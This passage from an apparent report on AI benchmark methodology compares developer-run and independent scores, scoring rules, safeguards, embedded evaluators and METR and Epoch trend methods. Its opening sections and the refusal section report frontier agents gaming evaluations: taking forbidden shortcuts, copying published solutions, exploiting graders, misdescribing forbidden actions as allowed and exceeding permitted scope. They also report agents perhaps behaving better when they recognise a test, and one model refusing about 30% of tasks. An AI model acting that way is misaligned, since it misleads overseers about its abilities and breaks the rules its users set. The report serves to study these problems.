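| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.0% |

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each of AISI's rates covers 475 attempts, which would be five attempts at each of 95 tasks. If all the attempts were independent, the standard errors would be between 1.2 and 1.6 points, and the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about three standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance, but repeated attempts at the same task may not be independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than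 that. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. It thinks the way developers train their models matters more.

Opus 4.7 hardly ever submitted a shortcut on SWE-Marathon but tried one in about one in eleven security attempts. The difference is partly due to definitions, since AISI also counted shortcuts that the agent abandoned or that failed. The tasks also contribute, because in a security task the agent has to break into something and may misread the rules about which targets are permitted. In AISI's tests, models often described their forbidden actions as allowed, and said they were wrong less than half the time.

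Successful cheating is much rarer in the records of CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's old transcripts for attempts that had passed because of a shortcut. They found that these made up at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, they found that 0.1% of attempts had passed because the agent obtained the solution and 0.2% because it exploited the grader. These rates are low partly because they exclude shortcuts that failed.

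Researchers can also plant shortcuts in tasks to see which agents take them, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) did with machine-learning tasks. Of the seven agents tested, Kimi K2.5 took the shortcuts least often, in 20.8% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 most often, in 76.1%. A prompt that stressed the need for a valid result lowered the average rate by only about six percentage points. Terminal-Bench's instruction not to look up solutions seems to work better, perhaps because a rule against one specific action is easier to follow than a general request for valid work.

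The unit of counting also has a large effect on reported cheating rates. For its software tasks, *CheatBench* (2026) counts a task as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. An agent that cheats in 10% of attempts, independently each time, would cheat at least once in 41% of tasks with five attempts each. A low score doesn't prove that an agent is honest, because CheatBench records only whether the agent took the opportunities to cheat that the benchmark's designers had planted.

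AISI and Desai and colleagues both treat their rates as minimums, since a reviewer can miss a shortcut that leaves no trace. A model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal cheating. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases.

Shortcuts can also have consequences outside the benchmark. In a 2026 testing incident, AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks and identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the permitted scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI.

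### Scoring an attempt that used a shortcut

Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 attempts and a reviewer finds that ten of the passes relied on a shortcut. If the tester still counts those ten as passes, the score is 50%. If the tester counts them as failures, it is 40%. If the tester drops the ten attempts, it is 40 out of 90, or 44%. The tester could also close the loophole and run the ten again, which could give anything from 40% to 50%.

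The way copied solutions are counted can change a model's score substantially. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, the engineers found that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the source, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. Counting all 351 as failures would have lowered its score on the 731 tasks by 48 points, while using the results with access blocked lowers it by about 16.

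Repeating the attempts with access blocked is the best way to measure ability, because an agent that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the work. In two thirds of the cases where an agent had copied a solution, it also succeeded without copying. Some of the remaining score may still come from memory, which blocking access can't prevent. Counting shortcuts as failures is more appropriate if the question is whether a user can rely on the agent, since the user wanted the work done within the rules.

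SWE-Marathon's graders gave no credit for the 132 shortcuts that agents submitted. GPT-5.5 submitted one in 26% of its attempts, so a grader that accepted them all would have raised its average by 26 percentage points, in a benchmark where no configuration scored above 30%. Scoring these attempts as zero may also understate what GPT-5.5 can do. In one scaffold, 24 of the 42 failures that Desai and colleagues analysed involved shortcuts, and some of those attempts might have succeeded if the agent had spent its time on the task.

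AISI has people read the transcripts behind its published results to keep shortcuts from raising the scores. To the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in those results, but it can't rule out undetected cases. This review takes time and isn't always enough. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can run similar checks on their own results. The AI company Poolside found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were open to shortcuts, and closed those it could before testing. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a model and human reviewers then found no significant cheating in its runs. Such checks are worthwhile because a weak grader can make a benchmark's scores meaningless. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which a program that solved no tasks scored 100% on SWE-bench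 Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench.

Scores from before and after such a repair aren't comparable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a competing repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose builders blocked leaks and corrected 102 tasks. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, its score fell by 23 percentage points.

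### Refusals and signs that a model recognises a test

Transcripts show that models sometimes fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. AISI reviewed 6,390 attempts at its security tasks by nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. One model refused to work in about 30% of its attempts. It sent its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Other models gave up partway through and asked for help from a user who didn't exist.

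If a model that would succeed in half its attempts refuses 30% of them at random, its average success rate falls to 35%. Random refusals would hardly change the figure AISI reported, which was the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. But if a model refused the same tasks every time, it would get no credit for any of them. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had never tried.

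Broken tasks can affect an agent's behaviour as well as its score. AISI once misconfigured a security task, which made it impossible to solve, and one model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it set off a security alert. Reviewers who count shortcuts without checking the tasks may therefore blame the model for behaviour that a faulty task encouraged, although the model still broke the rules.

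Models also sometimes write that they are being tested, and they can have good reason to think so. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. In October, AISI published a follow-up to its testing incident, in which it replayed the scenario with other models. Newer Claude models took fewer forbidden actions and more often wrote that they were being tested.

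The newer models may be better behaved, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. In the second case, they could break rules more often in real use. We can't tell which from the transcripts, since a model may mention a test without acting on the idea, or recognise one without writing it down. Newer models also don't always behave better. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took a certain kind of forbidden action in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

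If an agent recognises that it is being tested, this is less of a problem for scores that measure ability. An agent that rebuilds a program has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent could have held back. The rate at which agents take shortcuts is the least certain of these results, because it is meant to predict how they will behave when nobody is testing them.

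## Why developer-run and independent results differ

Two careful testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and publish different scores, even if every task works and no agent cheats. Comparing the developer's result with an outsider's shows how large the difference is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, includes four such pairs of results for earlier models. Two pairs are on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and two are on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a related set of 70 command-line tasks that scientists based on research work.

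### Four pairs of scores

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's score | Public leaderboard's score | Version | Scaffold | Time limit | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 51.8% | Public | Claude Code | 8 hours | 15 and 5 |
| Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0% | 44.5% | Public, safeguards on | Claude Code | 8 hours | 15 and 5 |
| Opus 5, Terminal-Bench-Science | 29.0% | 30.0% | Public | Claude Code | not given | 12 and 3 |
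| Fable 5, Terminal-Bench-Science | 24.7% | 21.4% | Public, safeguards on | Claude Code | not given | 10 and 3 |

Both models were already public, so the two testers presumably used the same checkpoint. Anthropic's score is higher in two pairs and lower in the other two, and the average difference is less than 0.1 points. Chance could explain each difference, since two tests of the same agent, one with 990 attempts and the other with 330, could easily differ by two or three points.

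Anthropic chose to publish these comparisons, and a developer has less reason to publish an embarrassing one. Still, they show that a developer and an outsider can get nearly the same result when they use the same tasks, scaffold and limits. Anthropic says close agreement was harder to get on earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, where scores depended heavily on time limits and on the test machines' memory and processing power. It thinks that which service hosts the containers could still affect a few tasks.

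### Different tasks under one name

The gap on SWE-bench Pro is much larger, and the independent scores are higher. Anthropic reports 79.2% for Opus 5 and 81.2% for Fable 5.1. On the version that Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired in October, both models solved more than 99% of the tasks. The repairs, which Anthropic could not have used in September, probably account for most of the difference.

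Developers also change the benchmarks themselves. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code, much as in MirrorCode. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. Dropping tasks that the correct answer fails is reasonable, but the score then covers only 166 tasks. If an agent averaged 60% on those and 20% on the other 34, Anthropic would report 60%, while an outsider running the full set would report about 53%. Anthropic also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark. It calls its version CritPT-Corrected, which distinguishes it from the original.

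### Safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The standard error of that 5.1-point gap is about 2.5 points, given the number of attempts. The safeguards therefore probably lowered the score, but the reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points.

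Results for the previous generation follow the same pattern. Fable 5 scored 42% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos 5 scored 45%. On version 2.1, the scores were 84.3% and 88%, according to jc-aiwiki, a third-party digest of Anthropic's June system card. The gap on SWE-bench Pro was only 0.3 points (80% and 80.3%), presumably because ordinary software repairs seldom trigger the filters. These figures suggest that the 80.3% Wombatech listed for Fable 5 was Mythos 5's score.

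When the filters stop Fable 5, the task passes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a software vendor's summary of the same system card, reports that this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench. If those attempts account for the whole 3.7-point gap on version 2.1, the handover lowered their success rate by about 18 points. If the tasks were also of average difficulty, about 70% of those attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% when it does every task from the start, so either the filtered tasks were unusually hard or switching models partway through a task itself lowers the success rate.

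Safeguards can reduce a model's score on security benchmarks to zero. In an Anthropic chart reproduced by vibecodehq, Mythos 5 scored 88.4% on the Firefox test, 24.0% on OSS-Fuzz, 83.8% on CyberGym and 38.7% on CyScenarioBench, while Fable 5 scored 0.0% on all four. (Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, so it or vibecodehq may have copied the figure wrongly.) The zeros show what a member of the public could get from Fable 5 on these tests, but not what the same model can do for a customer with access to Mythos 5.

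Outside testers often cannot choose which version they test. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, nobody had published an independent evaluation of Mythos 5 at the June launch. The testing company Artificial Analysis had evaluated Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 taking over where necessary. The developer's headline results and the independent results therefore covered different products. Developers can also adjust their filters, as Anthropic did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so an outside tester's score may depend on the safeguards in place at the time.

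### Scaffolds and effort settings

In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Both results had ARC Prize's backing, so a stricter outside evaluator can't explain the 30-point difference. The difference is far larger than most of the scaffold effects Liu and Han measured on coding tasks, which suggests that coding results are a poor guide to how much the setup matters on other kinds of test.

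Tables comparing different companies' models can mix results from different scaffolds, the software around a model. Anthropic lists its own Terminal-Bench scores, obtained with its Claude Code, beside the public leaderboard's 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's Codex. This is a fair comparison of the two products, but it can't separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffolds.

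FrontierSWE v2 avoids this problem because its builder, Proximal, runs every model in the same minimal scaffold at maximum reasoning effort. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1, Opus 5 0.52, Fable 5 0.48 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.32. Anthropic's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore at least as large in Proximal's scaffold as on Terminal-Bench, although a minimal scaffold might still suit one company's models better than another's.

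These scores appear in several places, including Anthropic's system card and Epoch AI's benchmark pages. Epoch AI takes its figures from Proximal's leaderboard, and Anthropic also credits Proximal. Matching scores in all three places therefore come from a single measurement and don't confirm each other.

Results can also differ because of effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. More effort usually raises scores, but Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort on FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 software tasks from the AI company Cognition. At high effort, it more often added a comment or documentation edit that nobody had asked for, and the grader fails any solution that changes a file outside the task's scope, even if the change is useful. Anthropic reports the medium-effort score in its text, 63.6%, against 64.9% for Fable 5 at its second-highest setting. An outside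 evaluator who used maximum effort, as is common, would have reported a lower score for Fable 5.1.

### Checkpoints

Testers can run different versions of a model under the same public name. Epoch AI traces much of the dispute about Claude Mythos Preview to two checkpoints, an early internal one and the stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. Some outside tests had used the early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at security work, and those results supported the conclusion that Mythos Preview was nothing special. AISI's later tests of the April version, which included the first completion of "Cooling Tower", changed the comparison with GPT-5.5.

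When outsiders test a model before its release, it is hard to ensure that they test the same version the developer reports on. Anthropic reports its own results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from the final checkpoint unless it states otherwise. The outside testers it engages may receive different versions, some trained to refuse harmful requests and some not. Suppose an institute spends three weeks testing a version from early August, and the developer finishes training later that month. Both may publish results on launch day under the same model name. If the institute's score is lower, it could still be correct for the version it tested.

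A developer's own figures can change too. In Anthropic's April figures, Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym, but Epoch AI used 74%, following a note in the system card for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has also published more than one CVE-Bench score for some models, and Epoch AI uses the most recent. The seven-point difference between Anthropic's two reports is larger than any in the table of pairs above, so a developer and an outside evaluator can disagree without either having made a mistake.

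### Selective reporting

Choosing the best of several results raises a score even if nobody misreports anything. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% at each of five effort settings, and each measured score has a standard error of two points. The highest of the five scores will average about 62.3% because of random error. Anthropic published FrontierCode scores at every setting, so readers can see which results it chose from. It also published several results, including the FrontierCode one, in which Fable 5.1 did worse than an older Claude model, and a reasoning test on which GPT-5.6 Sol beat Fable 5.1.

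Evaluators also choose which errors to look for, and that choice is less visible. Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark, and found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected. Datacurve's audit had put the rate of such errors at about 1%. Anthropic's note doesn't give a rate, and it describes only the failures. Corrections from a review of failures can raise a score but not lower it, because finding invalid solutions that passed would require reviewing the successes too. Anthropic still reported the official score of 67.4%, which is the right practice when only the failures have been reviewed.

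A selective summary can also understate what AI can do. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was compatible with the central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was, omissions that only someone with access to the private report could point out.

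### The cost of an independent check

Outsiders could catch more of these differences if testing were cheaper. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that tests agents in shared scaffolds, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Each attempt cost less than $2 on average because most of the tasks were short.

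Long tasks cost far more to run. Opus 5.5 costs about $14 per attempt on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In September Anthropic reported 3,630 attempts on that benchmark across four models. At $14 each, they would have cost about $50,000, more than the academic project spent on all nine of its benchmarks. The actual cost may be quite different, since the models' prices differ and Anthropic doesn't pay list prices for its own models. But a developer can afford 15 attempts per task where an outsider runs only three or five.

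A single round of tests cost $40,000, so repeating everything eight times to measure how consistent the agents are would cost about $320,000. Testers can shrink an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best known shortcut is to keep only tasks that past agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. This shrinks the benchmark by a factor of 3.5 at most, so eight rounds would still cost more than $90,000.

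Spending more doesn't necessarily give a better score. In one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 to run scored 40%, while another scored 42% for $171. An outsider with little money can therefore publish a respectable result by using an efficient scaffold, but must first identify one. In one study, comparing agent configurations cost $22,000, and their costs on identical tasks differed by up to 33 times.

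By April 2026 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had stopped adding new models so that it could work on reliability. When independent testers fall behind, the developer's figures are often the only ones available in the weeks after a launch, when they get the most attention. Hugging Face suggests that testers publish the full record of every attempt in a common format, so that the next group can spend its money on new tests instead of repeating old ones. Some repetition is still worth paying for, because a group that reuses another's records also reuses its mistakes.

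### What each side does better

Unlike most outside testers, a developer can turn off a model's safeguards, try unreleased checkpoints, read every transcript and learn which settings suit the model. Its scores are therefore likely to come closest to the model's full ability. For a security benchmark, this may be the figure that matters, since an attacker might steal the weights or get around the safeguards.

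Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also argues for inside access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that outsiders have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, though the company may have used the model internally long before that. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.

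An independent tester has less to gain from a high score and can test several companies' models in the same way, which developers rarely do. Anthropic takes most of its figures for competitors from the competitors' own reports or from leaderboards, so a table in its system card may combine results from several testers. An independent tester's scores from a common setup are usually a better guide for choosing between two companies' models, even if a more suitable scaffold would raise both scores.

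Independent testers have less to gain from the results than developers do, but they can still have a stake in them. Datacurve audited SWE-bench Pro while introducing a competing benchmark, and a tester who needs early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. It would be most reliable for the developer and the independent tester to run the same tasks in the same scaffold, as in the Terminal-Bench pairs, and for the developer to report results from its specially adapted setup separately.

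### Outside evidence on Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it claimed "a leap" in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion for each skill.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined its fifteen or so benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap. Epoch AI explained that earlier comparisons had shown so little difference because several of the benchmarks first used were close to saturation, and that the gap became clear on harder ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

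Epoch AI did this analysis independently, but much of the data came from developers. It took OpenAI's results, and some of Anthropic's, from the companies' own system cards. Much of the jump came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-bench. Anthropic built SCONE-bench and contributed to ExploitGym. AISI's results are the strongest independent support, because a government institute built the networks and ran the tests. Epoch AI had to leave out the completed attempts on "Cooling Tower" because AISI had published no average for them, so the index may slightly understate the improvement.

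The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was much weaker, because no public benchmark of that skill was still hard enough. Epoch AI instead counted newly recorded vulnerabilities at 21 organisations. Serious ones were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, which fits Anthropic's account. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used Mythos Preview to search their own software, and more searching would have turned up more vulnerabilities even with an older model. The security startup AISLE says small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

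Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result doesn't prove that older models would have done as well. A proper test would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms each reported. Without such a test, Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Outside evidence clearly supported half of Anthropic's claim but didn't settle the rest.

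### Who pays, who grants access and who may redact

An evaluator who accepts no money from a developer may still depend on it for access, computing power and permission to publish. METR states on its home page that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens. This support helps with the cost of testing, but a company could make METR's work harder by withdrawing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a minimum standard under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

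The arrangement announced on October 15 gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the first large result, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR took no payment for the assessment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

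OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the four assessors. Their terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit takes no payment, while OpenAI pays for the computing and approves the staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team and a longer stay, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules on what Apollo may publish.

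| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six weeks, from early December | Six staff for four months |
| Access | Internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use; about 15 interviews | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests and transcripts | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
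| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions |

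None of these evaluators would meet the California report's stricter standard, which excludes contractual ties. Their work also differs from running a public leaderboard. Most of the OpenAI projects examine whether models behave as intended and whether the company's monitoring would detect when they don't. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

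OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

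Employees know which tests a company ran and didn't publish, but Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or the assessors can establish it by other means. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Similarly, under the rule on internal-only models, Transluce could know that an unreleased model scored much higher than the public one and be unable to publish the figure. The full findings would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

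In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. They still can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions, and METR says much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

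METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Being able to publish an unwelcome judgement makes an evaluator more independent, even if it can't publish most of the supporting evidence and readers have to take more on trust.

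A report without redactions can still leave out evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic report of February 2026, had no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see, so Anthropic had left that evidence out from the beginning.

Inside access can also leave an outsider dependent on the developer's measurements. One of METR's main figures in November came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'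 models. If the older scores were too low, they would exaggerate Anthropic's acceleration. If its models are less tuned to benchmarks, the industry-wide figure could be the misleading one.

Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Public benchmarks are easier to repeat. Anyone can run Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for about $4,700 and compare the result with the leaderboard, but redoing METR's full analysis requires access to Anthropic's private data.

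## Comparing scores across model generations

Charts of AI progress over several years rarely use the same test for every model. Builders revise or replace a test once scores reach the top, and companies withdraw old models before anyone can run them on the new version. Whoever draws the chart has to decide how to combine results from different tests, which can change how fast progress appears to be.

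### Saturated benchmarks and missing models

MMLU, a set of questions on subjects from history to genetics, was a standard test of early language models. Timothy Lee reports that scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without reproducing those errors, and companies have stopped reporting results. Its successor, Humanity's Last Exam, appeared in early 2025 with a best score of 13.4%. Scores on the two tests can't be combined into one series, because the percentages don't show how much harder the new questions are.

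Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, but some last only months. In June 2026, Epoch AI still counted ExploitBench, the test on vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, among the unsaturated security benchmarks. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%. If OpenAI used the standard scoring, the model took full control with all 41 vulnerabilities, and no later model can score higher. Developers also stop reporting some benchmarks because the tests are flawed, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

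Test conditions can also change while a benchmark keeps its name. OpenAI ran its capture-the-flag tasks in one setup for o3 and earlier models and in a "refactored" setup from GPT-5 onwards, and Epoch AI keeps the two sets of results separate. On AISI's simulated networks, GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens, while the later models in Epoch AI's data had 100 million. Epoch AI kept the GPT-4o result because its performance had stopped improving long before it reached the limit. If an older model's performance was still improving when it ran out of tokens, part of a newer model's apparent lead comes from the larger budget.

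Old models often cannot be rerun to make their scores comparable with those of newer ones. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer public, the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too weak at release to affect the trend. METR tested o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew those models.

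New models can also become unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 did when Anthropic suspended access to them for a time after their launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that outside testers could count Fable 5's refusals as failures or accept Claude Opus 4.8's answers instead, so a chart of successive models may include a Fable 5 score based partly on an older model's answers.

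### New versions under an old name

On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis was ranking models on version 4.0, on which Anthropic measured a score of 55.8% for Fable 5.1. A chart labelled only "Terminal-Bench" could show the same model's score falling by about 36 points in a month.

A model that has run on both versions of the benchmark can be used to estimate how their difficulty differs, but the estimate may depend on the model. Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0, which makes the new version look about 11 points easier. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only about three points, from 34.4% to 37.3%. Some of the difference between these gains may be chance. The maintainers also changed the time limit and the set of tasks, and either change could help one model more than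 another.

Version 2 of FrontierSWE, released in September, has twice as many tasks as the first. Agents failed almost every task in the first version when it launched, whereas Fable 5.1 averaged 57% on the second. Better models must account for some of that rise, but the two results can't show how much because they come from different sets of tasks.

Epoch AI lists version 2 under its own name and uses the average of five attempts per task. The public leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five, so joining an average from one version to a best result from the other would add a further jump in the scores.

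### How METR's trend changed with its tasks

METR published estimates from both versions of its suite, which makes the effect of the change easier to see. For models released since 2024, the time horizon doubles every 109 days on version 1.0 and every 89 days on version 1.1. Over a year, that is about tenfold growth on version 1.0 and 17-fold on version 1.1.

Yet most of the tasks were the same. METR kept 155 of the original 170, and these made up about two thirds of the new suite, although it revised some of them. The trend became steeper because the estimates for old models fell while those for recent models rose:

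| Model | Horizon on version 1.0 | Horizon on version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 877 days apart, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one. On average, it doubled every 188 days on the old suite and every 148 days on the new one.

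The new doubling time for models since 2023, 131 days, lies inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited evidence that the two estimates agree. As METR points out, the interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks stayed the same. The two trends also use different sets of models, with 17 record-setting models on the old suite and 11 on the new one.

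At the same time, METR switched its testing software from its own system, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, perhaps because Vivaria's scaffold suited them better. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran in both systems had almost the same horizons in each. METR therefore attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

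The long-term doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old estimates in the new trend.

At the top of the suite, a single task can change a model's estimate substantially. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to roughly eight or 20 hours.

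### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is meant to avoid these breaks. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

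expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model at 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI sets the arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

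An invented example shows how the linking works. Three models have taken two benchmarks, and only the middle model has taken both:

| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not run | 130 (fixed) |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 143.9 |
| New | not run | 50% | 157.7 |

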